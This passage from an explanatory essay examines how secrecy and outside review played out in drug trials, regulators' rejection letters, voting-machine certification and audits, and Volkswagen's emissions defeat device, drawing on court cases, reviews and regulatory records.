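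Healy, a coauthor of the reanalysis and a witness against GSK in court, writes that the company had told the FDA that Study 329 was negative and that the agency agreed. An internal document in which the company admitted the study was negative came out at an FDA hearing in 2004, and New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud the same year. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents, a use the FDA had never approved.

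Even so, the journal did not mark the article until September 2025, when it added a notice alerting readers to unspecified concerns. The notice came three weeks after a lawyer sued to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Retraction Watch reports that a judge has since dismissed the suit. In August 2026, Gong, Zeng and colleagues were still working out how much older trials with poor data had influenced estimates of which drugs help adolescents (*Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*).

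### Checking press releases against rejection letters

When the FDA decides that it cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For years it treated letters about unapproved drugs as confidential, so the public had to rely on the company's account. Six FDA employees were able to compare the two. *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (Gaffney, 2015) describes how they broke 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 into 687 separate statements of what was wrong and looked for each one in the company's press release.

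FDA researchers found 93 of the statements in the complete response letters, or 14 percent, in company press releases. The rate was about the same for statements about safety and effectiveness. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reports that companies issued no press release for 18 percent of the letters.

The 14 percent figure may make companies look worse than they were, because nobody expects a short press release to repeat every technical complaint. Other omissions are harder to excuse. Thirty-two letters called for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, but the press releases disclosed this for only 19 of them. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned it.

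### Europe: companies must justify each secret

The European Union has gone furthest in opening study reports. After a complaint from Danish researchers and criticism from the European Ombudsman, EMA announced in November 2010 that it would release reports on request once it had decided whether to approve a drug. In 2014 it adopted a second policy of publishing reports on new applications without waiting for a request, and the first of these reports went online in October 2016. Companies propose redactions and must justify them to EMA. Users must agree not to use the reports to get their own drugs approved.

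The policy survived the companies' legal objections, but a staff shortage stopped most publication for almost five years. EMA suspended publication in December 2018, when Britain's departure from the EU forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines. People in the EU could still request individual reports, but they had to know what to ask for and wait. EMA resumed publication in September 2023, first for drugs with new active substances, and extended it to further applications in 2025.

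Two companies had meanwhile tried to stop EMA from releasing reports that others had requested. PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a study report on its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, and MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology reports on a flea and tick treatment. Both argued that EMA should presume such reports confidential as a whole. Advocate General Hogan, an adviser to the Court of Justice, agreed, but the Court rejected the argument in January 2020. It held that EMA may release a report unless the company shows, for specific passages, how disclosure would harm its commercial interests. The company must show more than a hypothetical risk that a rival will misuse the information.

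### Canada: release without a promise of silence

Canada's Parliament passed the Protecting Canadians from Unsafe Drugs Act in 2014. The law, known as Vanessa's Law, is named after Vanessa Young, a 15-year-old who died after taking a stomach drug. It lets the health minister give confidential business information about a drug, without the company's consent, to someone who works to protect public health.

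Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, asked Health Canada, the national regulator, for study reports on Tamiflu, Relenza and three vaccines against human papillomavirus. Health Canada insisted that he first sign a confidentiality agreement. He refused, as he had refused similar terms from Roche. In *Doshi v. Canada* (2018) the Federal Court found Health Canada's blanket demand unreasonable, since Parliament had passed the relevant law to make trial data more open, and ordered the regulator to release the reports.

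Under regulations introduced in 2019, most clinical information in a drug application stops being confidential business information once Health Canada decides on the application, and the regulator publishes it online. Companies can still keep confidential any test methods that only they use and any data they did not rely on in the application. Researchers therefore no longer need to qualify under Vanessa's Law or accept conditions to read most new reports.

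### The United States: open letters, closed reports

American researchers have no similar right to full study reports. In 2018 the FDA asked companies to volunteer their reports for publication, and it published reports on one drug before ending the pilot. The journalist Charles Seife requested records under the Freedom of Information Act on eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that the FDA had approved in 2016 after a trial with only 12 boys. The agency and the manufacturer, Sarepta, withheld parts of the study reports under Exemption 4, and the Second Circuit ruled in their favor in *Seife v. FDA*.

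The Seife and PTC Therapeutics cases concerned the same kind of document, for drugs against the same disease. The American judges accepted an executive's account of the commercial harm from disclosure, but the European Court required specific evidence and found PTC's too general. European law also allows disclosure despite commercial harm when there is an overriding public interest.

The FDA has become more open about its rejection letters. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of them under the slogan "radical transparency". Wicks and Butler (2025) point out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that these letters concerned drugs the agency had later approved, and that most were already public. The September release was more useful because it contained 89 previously unpublished letters on pending or withdrawn applications. The FDA also promised to publish future letters promptly.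 The policy may have changed what companies volunteer. When the FDA rejected a rare-disease drug from Disc in February 2026, the company published the letter itself, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*.

The policy has been unstable since then:

- **April 2026:** A law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed manufacturer to stop publishing letters, and the agency paused.
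- **July:** The agency confirmed the pause and days later posted 14 letters. Officials also gave notice of a rule that would provide a legal basis for publication, as BioCentury reported.
- **October:** The agency renewed its commitment in FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026).
- **November:** Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported an apparent second pause on the 12th.
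- **December:** By the 2nd, the agency had posted two letters that it had sent to companies in mid-November, according to Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*.

In late 2026 the FDA was publishing at least some letters within weeks, but its legal authority to do so was still in dispute. Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*, note that the agency had long considered letters on unapproved drugs exempt from disclosure and changed that position without the usual public notice and comment. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert* argues that publication breaks the agency's own regulations. A company that sued would have a plausible case, at least until a new rule takes effect.

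Redactions can make published letters hard to use. Entire sections of one of the July letters were unreadable, according to PharmaVoice. Redaction also takes staff. In Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner recalls that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, had favoured publishing the letters but dropped the idea. Gottlieb later explained that the obstacle was the number of people needed to redact the letters, never industry's objections.

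### Patients, rivals and bad reanalyses

Companies object to releasing trial data for different reasons, and a remedy for one objection may not address another. One objection is patient privacy. Study reports contain listings of individual patients, and someone with a rare disease may be recognisable from age, country and medical history even without a name. Redacting those details protects most patients and hinders outside reviewers only slightly. But reviewers sometimes need the details, as they did to reclassify the harms in Study 329, where GSK kept the data on its own system and let the researchers analyse them there. This protects patients better than publication does, but the company still decides who gets access.

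The April petition, as quoted in learninghealthadam's *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?*, argued that a rejection letter gives competitors "a detailed roadmap" for avoiding the same deficiencies. The FDA agrees that competitors would learn from the letters and counts this as a benefit, because companies now repeat one another's mistakes. A company that paid for a failed trial loses an advantage when others learn why it failed. But repeating a flawed trial exposes more patients to a drug or a placebo without producing a usable answer, and protecting those patients matters more than protecting the company's head start.

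Study reports seem to contain few commercially valuable secrets. Doshi and colleagues found nothing commercially sensitive in the lightly redacted Tamiflu reports from EMA. By its own count, EMA accepted commercial redactions on only about one in 10,000 pages it published in the policy's first year. European law also bars competitors for years from relying on a new drug's trial data to win approval, even if they have read the data.

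There seems to be no published study showing that releasing trial reports reduced investment or the number of new drugs in Europe or Canada. This is weak evidence that release is harmless, because companies develop drugs for the whole world and a loss of investment caused by one regulator's policy would be hard to detect. EMA's long suspension also complicates any before-and-after comparison. But companies have had since 2010 to produce an example of serious damage, and they have mostly offered courts predictions instead.

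The remaining objection is that outsiders will search the data until they find something alarming. The history of GSK's diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) gives this some support. In a 2004 legal settlement, GSK agreed to post its trial results online, and in 2007 outside researchers used them to argue that the drug raised the risk of heart attack. In 2010 the EMA suspended the drug and the FDA restricted its use. In 2013, after experts had re-examined a large trial, the FDA concluded that the drug did not raise that risk compared with standard treatments, and lifted most of the restrictions. Patients may have lost a useful drug for a time. Still, companies can also mislead with selected data, and others can correct a poor reanalysis only if they can see the same files. Requiring reviewers to register their plans in advance, as Doshi and colleagues suggest, would catch much of the selective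 searching.

### How much of the harm secrecy caused

Roche chose to withhold its Tamiflu study reports, and until 2011 regulators' confidentiality practices kept reviewers from getting them from regulators instead. The reviewers published serious criticisms within about a year of receiving EMA's files, so secrecy probably delayed those criticisms by two years or more. It is much less certain that earlier access would have prevented the stockpiles. The drug's label had carried the FDA's contrary view since long before the pandemic, and health agencies on three continents made their claims anyway. Some officials might have stockpiled even a weak drug when they had no better one. The trials still cannot show whether Tamiflu prevents pneumonia because Roche failed to define pneumonia, a problem that secrecy did not cause.

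The main fault in Study 329 was a misleading article. Confidentiality protected it for about three years, while doctors could read the article but not the company's internal assessment or what the FDA knew. After 2004 the essential facts were public. The reanalysis made the case against the article much stronger. The journal then waited another ten years to warn its readers, and no disclosure rule would have made it act.

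Secrecy was a larger part of the problem with the rejection letters than in the other cases. The FDA had identified the problems in writing, but the public did not know about them because the agency kept the letters confidential and companies did not disclose everything in them. Publishing the letters fixes that directly. The secrecy probably did limited harm to patients when the drug was not on sale, although volunteers in later trials had reason to want the information. The danger is greater when the FDA rejects a new use for a drug already on sale, because American doctors can still prescribe it for that use, as they did with Paxil for adolescents.

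## Letting outside experts inspect the product: voting machines

Experts on voting machines can examine the product itself if someone gives them a machine and its source code, whereas outside reviewers of a drug trial work from records of tests that ended years earlier. In the United States, private companies make the machines, and states and counties buy them. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress offered states more than $3 billion to modernise their elections (Reddix-Smalls 2009, *Individual Liberties and Intellectual Property Protection*). Many counties bought touchscreen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory, so a recount would repeat any error the software had made in storing them.

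### How laboratories certified the machines

A vendor that wanted to sell a voting system first hired and paid a private laboratory to test it against federal standards. State officials then decided whether to approve it, sometimes after running their own tests. Joseph Lorenzo Hall, a researcher at Berkeley, put the cost of federal certification at $150,000 to $400,000 per system. Nondisclosure agreements covered the laboratory's report and all its communications with the vendor. Vendors argued that releasing this material would give away intellectual property and make the machines easier to attack. The public could therefore learn that a machine had passed, but not how the laboratory had tested it.

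Some states also required vendors to put their source code in escrow, leaving a copy with a third party that releases it only under agreed conditions. Wisconsin legislators first proposed giving the code to anyone who asked, then settled for escrow. A stored copy is useful in a later dispute, but escrow does not ensure that anyone reads the code.

In 2003 outsiders got to read some of this code by accident, when files belonging to Diebold, whose voting systems were used in 37 states, appeared on the internet. Four computer scientists studied the program that ran the company's touchscreens. Their paper, *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004), reports that a voter could program a home-made smartcard to cast many votes or close the polling station early. The machines also did not check which computer they were sending results to, so someone on the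 same network could alter the totals on the way.

The researchers had only one part of the system, in a version from April 2002. But Maryland and Ohio then hired consultants, who found many of the same flaws in newer versions. One team used altered smartcards to vote repeatedly in a mock election. Keeping the code secret had also given little protection. Kohno and colleagues concluded that outsiders could have discovered and carried out even the most serious attacks without seeing the code.

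The laboratories had missed these flaws despite their access to the code, and in some cases they hadn't looked. Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006) reviewed Diebold software for California in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*, partly because the laboratories had never thoroughly tested AccuBasic scripts, small programs that ran on two Diebold machines.

The laboratory Ciber had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems. In the summer of 2006 the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that was taking over laboratory accreditation, found that Ciber could not document that it was running all the required tests. The commission stopped Ciber from approving new machines. In the November elections, voters used machines that Ciber had passed. The public did not find out about the commission's decision until January 2007, when Drew (2007) reported it in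 *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting*.

The commission's files show how basic the problems were. The commission had to forbid Ciber to rely on test plans suggested by the manufacturers, according to *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application* (Wilkey, 2007). In February 2007 Wilkey, the commission's executive director, wrote to Ciber that it still needed to develop its tests for security and accurate counting. Ciber had said it was unaware of many of the requirements and had expected a partner laboratory to cover them. The commission ended Ciber's application that June, after key staff had left and Ciber had failed to report it. A national programme accredited Ciber in 2008.

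Anyone who compared Ciber's reports with the federal standards could have asked where the security tests were, but the nondisclosure agreements kept those reports from the people most likely to ask. More access would still not have fixed Ciber's poor testing.

### Sarasota's missing votes

In November 2006, voters in Sarasota County, Florida, used the iVotronic, a paperless touchscreen machine made by Election Systems & Software (ES&S). In the race for the 13th congressional district, 18,412 of the county's ballots recorded no choice, nearly 13 percent, compared with about 2 percent in neighbouring Manatee County. *Results of GAO's Testing of Voting Systems Used in Sarasota County* (Barkakati, 2008) reports that the Republican, Vern Buchanan, beat the Democrat, Christine Jennings, by 369 votes out of 238,249.

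The missing votes probably changed the winner. In *Florida's District 13 Election in 2006*, Ash and Lamperti looked at about 12,000 of these ballots on which people had voted in all five statewide races. They assumed that these people would have split in the House race the same way as other voters who chose the same number of Democrats. On that assumption, Jennings would have gained about 3,300 votes on Buchanan.

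Jennings sued and asked to examine the source code. Judge William Gary refused because the code was a trade secret and her request rested on "nothing more than speculation and conjecture", as IT World Canada reported. The judge noted that two tests had found the machines completely accurate, according to passages of the ruling that readers posted under Schneier's *Ensuring the Accuracy of Electronic Voting Machines* (2007). Jennings therefore needed evidence of a fault before she could search the code for one. In June 2007 an appeals court let the refusal stand because she could challenge it later in an ordinary appeal, and so did not decide whether the trade secret should outweigh her claim (Browning, 2007, *Jennings v. Elections Canvassing Com'n*).

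By then, eight computer scientists commissioned by Florida in December 2006 had read the code, and ES&S had sent two of its developers to answer their questions. Yasinsac, Wagner and colleagues (2007) unanimously concluded in *Software Review and Security Analysis* that the software had not caused or contributed to the missing votes. ES&S had wanted the right to review and edit the report before its release, but Yasinsac said nobody had shown the team those terms and no member had agreed to them, according to The Brad Blog.

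The team published its findings about the missing votes and gave the state three confidential appendices containing proprietary information and details of unrelated defects. This division was mostly sensible, but it left a gap in the public analysis. Another study had linked the missing votes to an error message in the machines' logs. The team traced the message to a harmless bug and to actions by poll workers, but put part of that analysis in a confidential appendix. It assured readers that the public part contained everything relevant, but they could not confirm this.

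Another limit, which Rubin (2007) pointed out in *The FSU report on the ES&S iVotronic used in Sarasota County*, was that the team had read the code that was supposed to be on the machines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, tested whether the machines actually held that code. GAO staff watched ES&S rebuild the software from Florida's escrowed source code and confirmed that it matched the certified version. They then extracted the software from 115 machines chosen at random from 1,499, and all 115 copies matched too. If 60 of the 1,499 machines had carried different software, the chance of a sample that size missing all of them would have been less than 1%. GAO also entered votes in 112 different ways and deliberately misaligned the touchscreens on two machines. The machines recorded every selection as displayed.

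The ballot's layout is a better explanation for the undervotes. The first screen showed only the Senate race, under a bright blue banner. The second screen showed the House race at the top, with two candidates and no banner of its own, and below it a long list of candidates for governor under another blue banner. Many voters seem to have overlooked the House race. Frisina, Herron and colleagues, whose abstract appears in *Undervotes in Florida* (2006), thought the layout almost certainly caused the problem. Their best evidence came from Charlotte County, where 17 to 22 percent of voters left the attorney general's race blank, which shared a screen with the governor's race. Sarasota's paper absentee ballots did not have this problem.

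Some doubt remains, because ES&S had warned in August that the touchscreens could respond slowly, and Ash and Lamperti note that two other researchers considered the cause unclear. But three kinds of evidence suggest there was no hidden programming error, so refusing Jennings the code probably did not conceal one. The refusal probably did more damage to trust, because her side had to accept the word of experts picked by a state government that had already certified her opponent as the winner. The judge could have let her experts read the code under a protective order, which would have kept it from competitors.

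### Access as a condition of approval: North Carolina, California and Ohio

A candidate needs a court order to inspect a voting machine, but a state can refuse to buy one it has not examined. North Carolina tried this in 2005, after machines lost about 4,500 votes the year before. A new law required vendors to put all relevant source code in escrow and required the state to review it before certifying a system. Diebold sued, saying it could not hand over software that belonged to other companies, such as Microsoft's Windows, but a judge dismissed the suit.

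Three days later, the state elections board certified Diebold anyway. In *McCloy v. North Carolina State Board of Elections* (2005), heard in Wake County Superior Court, a voter's lawyer argued that the board could not have reviewed the code. The federal laboratories it relied on did not examine off-the-shelf software. The board's lawyer replied that it was following the law and had not finished the purchasing process. Diebold soon withdrew from the state rather than comply. The law worked as a condition of sale, but it demanded code that a vendor might have no power to disclose. A narrower law could have required the vendor's own code and a list of everything else on the machine.

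California went much further in 2007. Debra Bowen, the new secretary of state, hired the University of California to review systems that the state had already approved. The experts were to have complete source code, documentation and working machines, and to consider attacks by a vendor's employees as well as by outsiders (California Secretary of State, 2007). Some teams read the code and documents, while others, known as red teams, tried to break into the machines.

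EFF, a digital rights group, reports that the teams began work on 31 May and found a wide range of critical vulnerabilities within about two months. Bowen withdrew approval from the Diebold, Hart and Sequoia systems on 3 August and approved them again on condition that counties tightened security and checked more ballots by hand.

According to Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Bowen unconditionally withdrew approval of InkaVote Plus, the ES&S system used in Los Angeles County, because the company had not cooperated in the review. Reviewers completed a report on InkaVote's source code in October, and Bowen gave the system conditional approval in January 2008, according to the California Secretary of State. ES&S had apparently decided it would rather show reviewers its code than lose the state's largest county as a customer.

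The public reports described the flaws, and confidential annexes held the details needed to exploit them. Reports on the vendors' documentation were still unpublished in September, and Gideon (2007), in *Only Three-Quarters Of the Review Reports Have Been Released*, could not get a release date from Bowen's office. They are now public. CSAC (2007), the association of California counties, complained that Bowen had excluded election officials from the review despite repeated requests. Vendors objected that the red teams had attacked machines in a laboratory, without the guards, seals and poll workers of a real election. That objection is fair for estimating how likely an attack is, but officials need to know about the flaws to design good safeguards against them.

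Ohio followed with a review called EVEREST. Three academic teams had about ten weeks to examine machines and code from ES&S, Hart and Premier (Diebold's renamed voting business). *EVEREST* (McDaniel, Butler and colleagues, 2007) lists dozens of weaknesses by vendor. All ES&S ballot scanners of one model had the same key and accepted counterfeit ballots. Some attacks needed little more than a magnet and a handheld computer, according to BetaNews' *Ohio finds more vulnerabilities in voting systems* (2007).

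One of the machines was the iVotronic, the model that Florida's reviewers had cleared of losing votes in Sarasota. The Ohio teams found that someone could misalign its screen to block certain choices, and that a virus could compromise an entire election. The two reviews don't conflict, because Florida had asked only what caused the missing votes. Its reviewers warned that their report was not an endorsement of the machine, and described unrelated defects in the confidential appendices. A narrow question can keep a serious flaw out of the public report even when the experts have full access.

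Jennifer Brunner, Ohio's secretary of state, recommended banning touchscreens and counting paper ballots centrally, according to The Brad Blog's *'Critical Security Failures' Leads Ohio Sec. of State to Recommend Ban*. Many Ohio counties still kept their touchscreens for years, having already paid for them.

These two reviews are the best evidence that secrecy had let flaws persist. University teams found serious problems within weeks of gaining access to files that had been closed to them for years. The certification laboratories were also to blame, since they had the files all along. If they had tested properly, the public would have had less need for outside reviews.

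### Threats and nondisclosure agreements

Vendors could also try to control outside experts through their contracts with counties. After New Jersey's presidential primary in February 2008, county clerks noticed that totals printed by some Sequoia machines did not agree with one another. Union County planned to send machines to Ed Felten and Andrew Appel, computer scientists at Princeton. Sequoia warned the two that the examination would violate its licence and threatened legal action, and the county dropped the plan. Later that year, a judge in a separate lawsuit gave Appel's team access to machines and source code. The team traced the discrepancy to a programming error and showed that someone could install vote-stealing software in about seven minutes.

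The threat delayed the examination by months and, without the lawsuit, might have prevented it. A later copyright exemption for security research weakened one basis for such threats, but a county that has signed a restrictive licence may still be afraid to lend out its machines. Felten and Appel did not sell voting machines, so IPWatchdog's argument that trade secrecy keeps rivals from copying election vendors' work hardly applies to them.

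In Wisconsin, the dispute was about what experts could say after examining voting software. State law let Jill Stein, the Green Party's 2016 presidential candidate, have the software examined after she requested a recount, but her experts first had to promise to keep proprietary information confidential. ES&S and Dominion, another vendor, sued to make that promise cover any conclusion or criticism drawn from the code, according to AP's *Review of Wisconsin voting machines could be made public*. Judge Stephen Ehlke rejected their argument in December 2018, writing that an opinion formed from secret material "is not by itself proprietary information".

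If the companies had won, Stein's experts could have found that the software miscounted votes and been unable to tell voters. Ehlke's distinction keeps the code confidential but lets the experts make their conclusions public. But when the AP reported the ruling, more than two years after the election, the companies could still appeal and nobody had scheduled the examination. The agreement should have defined what counted as proprietary before anyone signed it.

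Hall had proposed a similar compromise in the years before these disputes. He argued that states could give access only to qualified experts if everything those experts wrote was public and unredacted. Limiting access to experts is workable for most commercial secrets, but full publication is harder to accept when a report explains how to attack machines that a state is about to use.

### The sealed Georgia report

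Georgia voters make their choices on a Dominion touchscreen, which prints a paper ballot showing those choices in words and in a QR code. Scanners count votes from the code, which voters cannot read. In a federal lawsuit over the system, Judge Amy Totenberg allowed Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, to examine the equipment. He and a colleague found several ways to install malicious software that could change votes.

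Halderman submitted the report in July 2021, and Totenberg sealed it. The following year she let the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, see it. CISA published an advisory in June 2022 describing nine vulnerabilities and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. The public had to wait until June 2023 for a redacted version of the report.

There were good reasons to delay publication. Hall had noted that election officials cannot repair a machine quickly. A software change usually needs new federal and state certification before counties can install it, so early publication may help attackers more than defenders. Officials also worried that people would cite the report as proof of fraud in the 2020 election, though it contained no such evidence.

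The case for release grew stronger. In January 2021, allies of Donald Trump had copied Georgia's voting software from a Coffee County elections office and shared it with others. The seal therefore kept Halderman's analysis from honest experts while an unknown number of people already had the software. Dominion had a certified update by March 2023, but Georgia announced it would not install it until after the 2024 election. Once the state had decided to leave the flaws in place, voters and officials elsewhere who used the same machines needed to know about them.

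The vendor, Dominion, had commissioned a review in its defence from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, and that review was sealed too. MITRE judged the attacks impractical, assuming that officials strictly controlled access to the machines. The breach in Coffee County made that assumption doubtful, but other experts could publish this criticism only after both reports came out.

The indefinite seal gave officials little reason to hurry. A seal of several months, with immediate notice to Dominion and CISA, would have given them time to act on the most dangerous details. The court could have set a date for releasing a version without attack instructions and required the state to justify any extension.

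Totenberg dismissed the lawsuit in March 2025, finding that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a personal injury that entitled them to sue. She made no finding that the machines were secure. Georgia's legislature had already passed a law in 2024 requiring that, by July 2026, scanners stop using the QR codes to count votes.

### Checking the result without trusting the software

Experts can read every line of a program and still miss an error, or read a different version from the one on the machines. Ron Rivest and John Wack proposed in 2006 that a voting system should be software-independent, meaning that an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in who wins. A paperless touchscreen fails this test. A system in which voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them can pass, since people can recount the paper. Kohno and colleagues had already observed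 that the correctness of the software matters much less when voters check paper records of their votes.

Counting every ballot by hand is slow. The statistician Philip Stark developed the risk-limiting audit, in which officials check a random sample of ballots and keep adding to it until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. They first choose a risk limit, which is the largest acceptable chance that the audit will approve a wrong result. If the evidence stays weak, they count every ballot.

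Suppose that machines report 55 percent for Ada and 45 percent for Ben, and officials set a risk limit of 5 percent. They draw paper ballots at random and keep a score that starts at 1. For each Ada ballot they multiply it by 1.1, which is her reported share divided by one half. For each Ben ballot they multiply it by 0.9. They can stop once the score reaches 20, because 1 divided by 20 is 5 percent. If the sample matches the reported result, the score rises like this:

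| Ballots drawn | For Ada | For Ben | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 165 | 135 | 4.5 |
| 600 | 330 | 270 | 20.2 |

If the election was really a tie, each ballot is as likely to multiply the score by 1.1 as by 0.9, so on average the score does not grow. A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, and officials likewise have at most that chance of wrongly confirming Ada. If Ben actually won, their chance is smaller still. A sample of 600 ballots split evenly would lower the score to about 0.05, and the count would continue.

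The same 600 ballots would be enough for a town or a large state, but close elections need far more. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of ballots to check. At Sarasota's margin of 369 votes, this method would require about ten times as many ballots as were cast, so officials would have to count every ballot by hand.

Colorado ran the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017. Georgia counted about five million paper ballots by hand after the 2020 presidential election, reading the printed words rather than the QR codes, and confirmed Joe Biden's victory without needing Dominion's source code. Federal guidelines adopted in 2021 require software independence, but they are voluntary unless a state adopts them. The Election Assistance Commission did not certify the first system under them until July 2025.

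An audit of paper ballots is reliable only if officials store the ballots securely and voters notice when a machine prints the wrong name. In a mock election run by University of Michigan researchers, machines changed one vote on every printed ballot, and only about 7 percent of participants told a poll worker without being prompted. Ballots that voters mark by hand avoid this problem.

An audit would not have recovered the missing votes in Sarasota either. Florida passed a law in May 2007 requiring most voters to use paper ballots and scanners, but Ash and Lamperti point out that a paper record of the 2006 election might only have confirmed 18,000 blank votes. Officials could have found the problem with the ballot beforehand by watching a few dozen people try to use it, without access to secret code.

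## Testing without the maker's help: vehicle emissions

Anyone with the right instruments can measure what comes out of a car's exhaust pipe without knowing how the engine works. In 2013 a small university team did this on California roads, and its results eventually led to the discovery of software that Volkswagen had used for years to cheat on emissions tests. Like an audit that checks voting machines against paper ballots, the road test measured what the product did, so the team didn't have to trust its code.

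### How a car passes its emissions test

Before selling a new model, a manufacturer must show that it meets limits on several pollutants. Diesel cars usually have the most trouble meeting the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog. A technician drives the car in place on rollers, following a fixed pattern of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main American test lasts about 31 minutes and simulates 11 miles of driving. Manufacturers run most of these tests themselves, and EPA repeats some of them. In Europe, a manufacturer can apply to the approval authority of any member state, and approval there lets it sell the car throughout the EU.

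Regulators publish the test conditions in full. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that independent laboratories can therefore repeat the test fairly, but manufacturers also know exactly what a test looks like. In the early 1990s, General Motors fixed a stalling problem in its Cadillacs by enriching the fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. The cars passed the official test because technicians ran it with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

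The Cadillacs had a defeat device, a part or piece of software that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving. *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) found that American and European law defined the term in almost the same words. Both banned defeat devices and allowed similar exceptions, above all to protect the engine from damage.

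American and European rules differed much more in what a manufacturer had to tell the regulator. In the United States, a manufacturer must list everything that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and adjusts the emission controls in response. It must justify each item that weakens the controls and explain why it is not a defeat device. EPA can demand further technical details and refuse approval. The European rules in force until 2016 did not say how a manufacturer should disclose software that adjusts the emission controls, who should review it, or by what criteria.

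The Clean Air Act bars American companies from keeping emission data, including test results, secret. But manufacturers generally claim the detailed descriptions of their control software as confidential business information, and the public copies of their applications omit these descriptions. Europe had no comparable filing until 2016, when the European Commission began requiring an "extended documentation package" on each model's auxiliary emission strategies, the European term for software that changes the emission controls under particular conditions. The rules required approval authorities to keep this package strictly confidential.

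### Three diesels on the road

European diesels emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to test diesels sold in the United States, where the limit was about a quarter of the European one, hoping to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. It asked for proposals in November 2012, according to a timeline from West Virginia University's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019). The centre proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

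Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) report in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that the team used the money to test three diesel cars, each with fewer than 15,000 miles on the odometer. The team checked the cars for fault codes, fitted them with portable instruments and drove them over five routes that included motorways, city streets and a mountain road. It also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also took the standard test at the laboratory of California's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB). The report identified the cars only by letter, but the university confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that Cars A and B were Volkswagens.

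| Car | NOx control | NOx on the road, compared with the US limit | NOx in CARB's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap that stores NOx | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | Urea injected into the exhaust | 5 to 20 times | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | Urea injected into the exhaust | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | Not tested |

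Car B averaged six times the limit on its long trip, although it stayed under it on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed. The team started every road test with a warm engine, which normally emits less NOx, so cold starts could not explain the results. Thompson and colleagues warned that their conclusions applied only to these three cars. They had not seen the software and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

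The team submitted its report in May 2014, and CARB and EPA asked Volkswagen to explain the results. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December it announced a voluntary recall to update the cars' software. CARB then tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much NOx on the road. Its engineers also changed the laboratory test to repeat one part of the standard cycle over and over. NOx emissions rose as the test went on, which none of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for.

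After more than a year of questioning Volkswagen without getting an adequate explanation, the agencies told the company that they would not approve its 2016 diesels for sale until it gave one. That threat led its engineers to admit to CARB on 3 September 2015 that the cars had a defeat device. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, three generations of cars had a second set of engine settings that was supposed to run only during certification tests.

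EPA's notice of violation, issued on 18 September, covered about 500,000 four-cylinder cars from model years 2009 to 2015, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. Volkswagen acknowledged that some 11 million cars worldwide had similar software. In November EPA sent a second notice about 85,000 cars with larger engines. Muncrief and colleagues report that the company at first denied that the software in these cars was a defeat device, while conceding that it had failed to declare it to EPA as the law required.

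### Copyright and the engine's code

Commentators soon asked whether copyright law had kept Volkswagen's software hidden. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, is no defence to breaking the lock, according to National Law Review's *Did the Digital Millennium Copyright Act Hinder Researchers in Discovering VW's Emissions* (2015). The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and in 2015 EFF was seeking one for research on vehicle software. Car makers opposed it, arguing that outsiders could not lawfully examine the code without permission and that people who got into it would break emissions rules.

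EPA opposed the exemption too, in a letter that Green Car Reports dates to 17 July 2015. Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM In Telling Copyright Office That Copyright Should Stop* quotes its reasons. EPA was taking action against companies that sold equipment for disabling emission controls, and said it could do so "more effectively" if breaking the locks remained illegal. It also questioned whether anyone needed the exemption, since manufacturers already had to provide access for lawful repairs.

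EPA had reason to worry, because some drivers remove emission controls to gain power or save fuel. But the Clean Air Act already prohibited tampering, and section 1201 also stopped people who only wanted to read the code. When EPA wrote the letter, it had known about the West Virginia results for more than a year. The Librarian granted the exemption in October 2015 but delayed its effect for a year, a delay EFF called unjustified.

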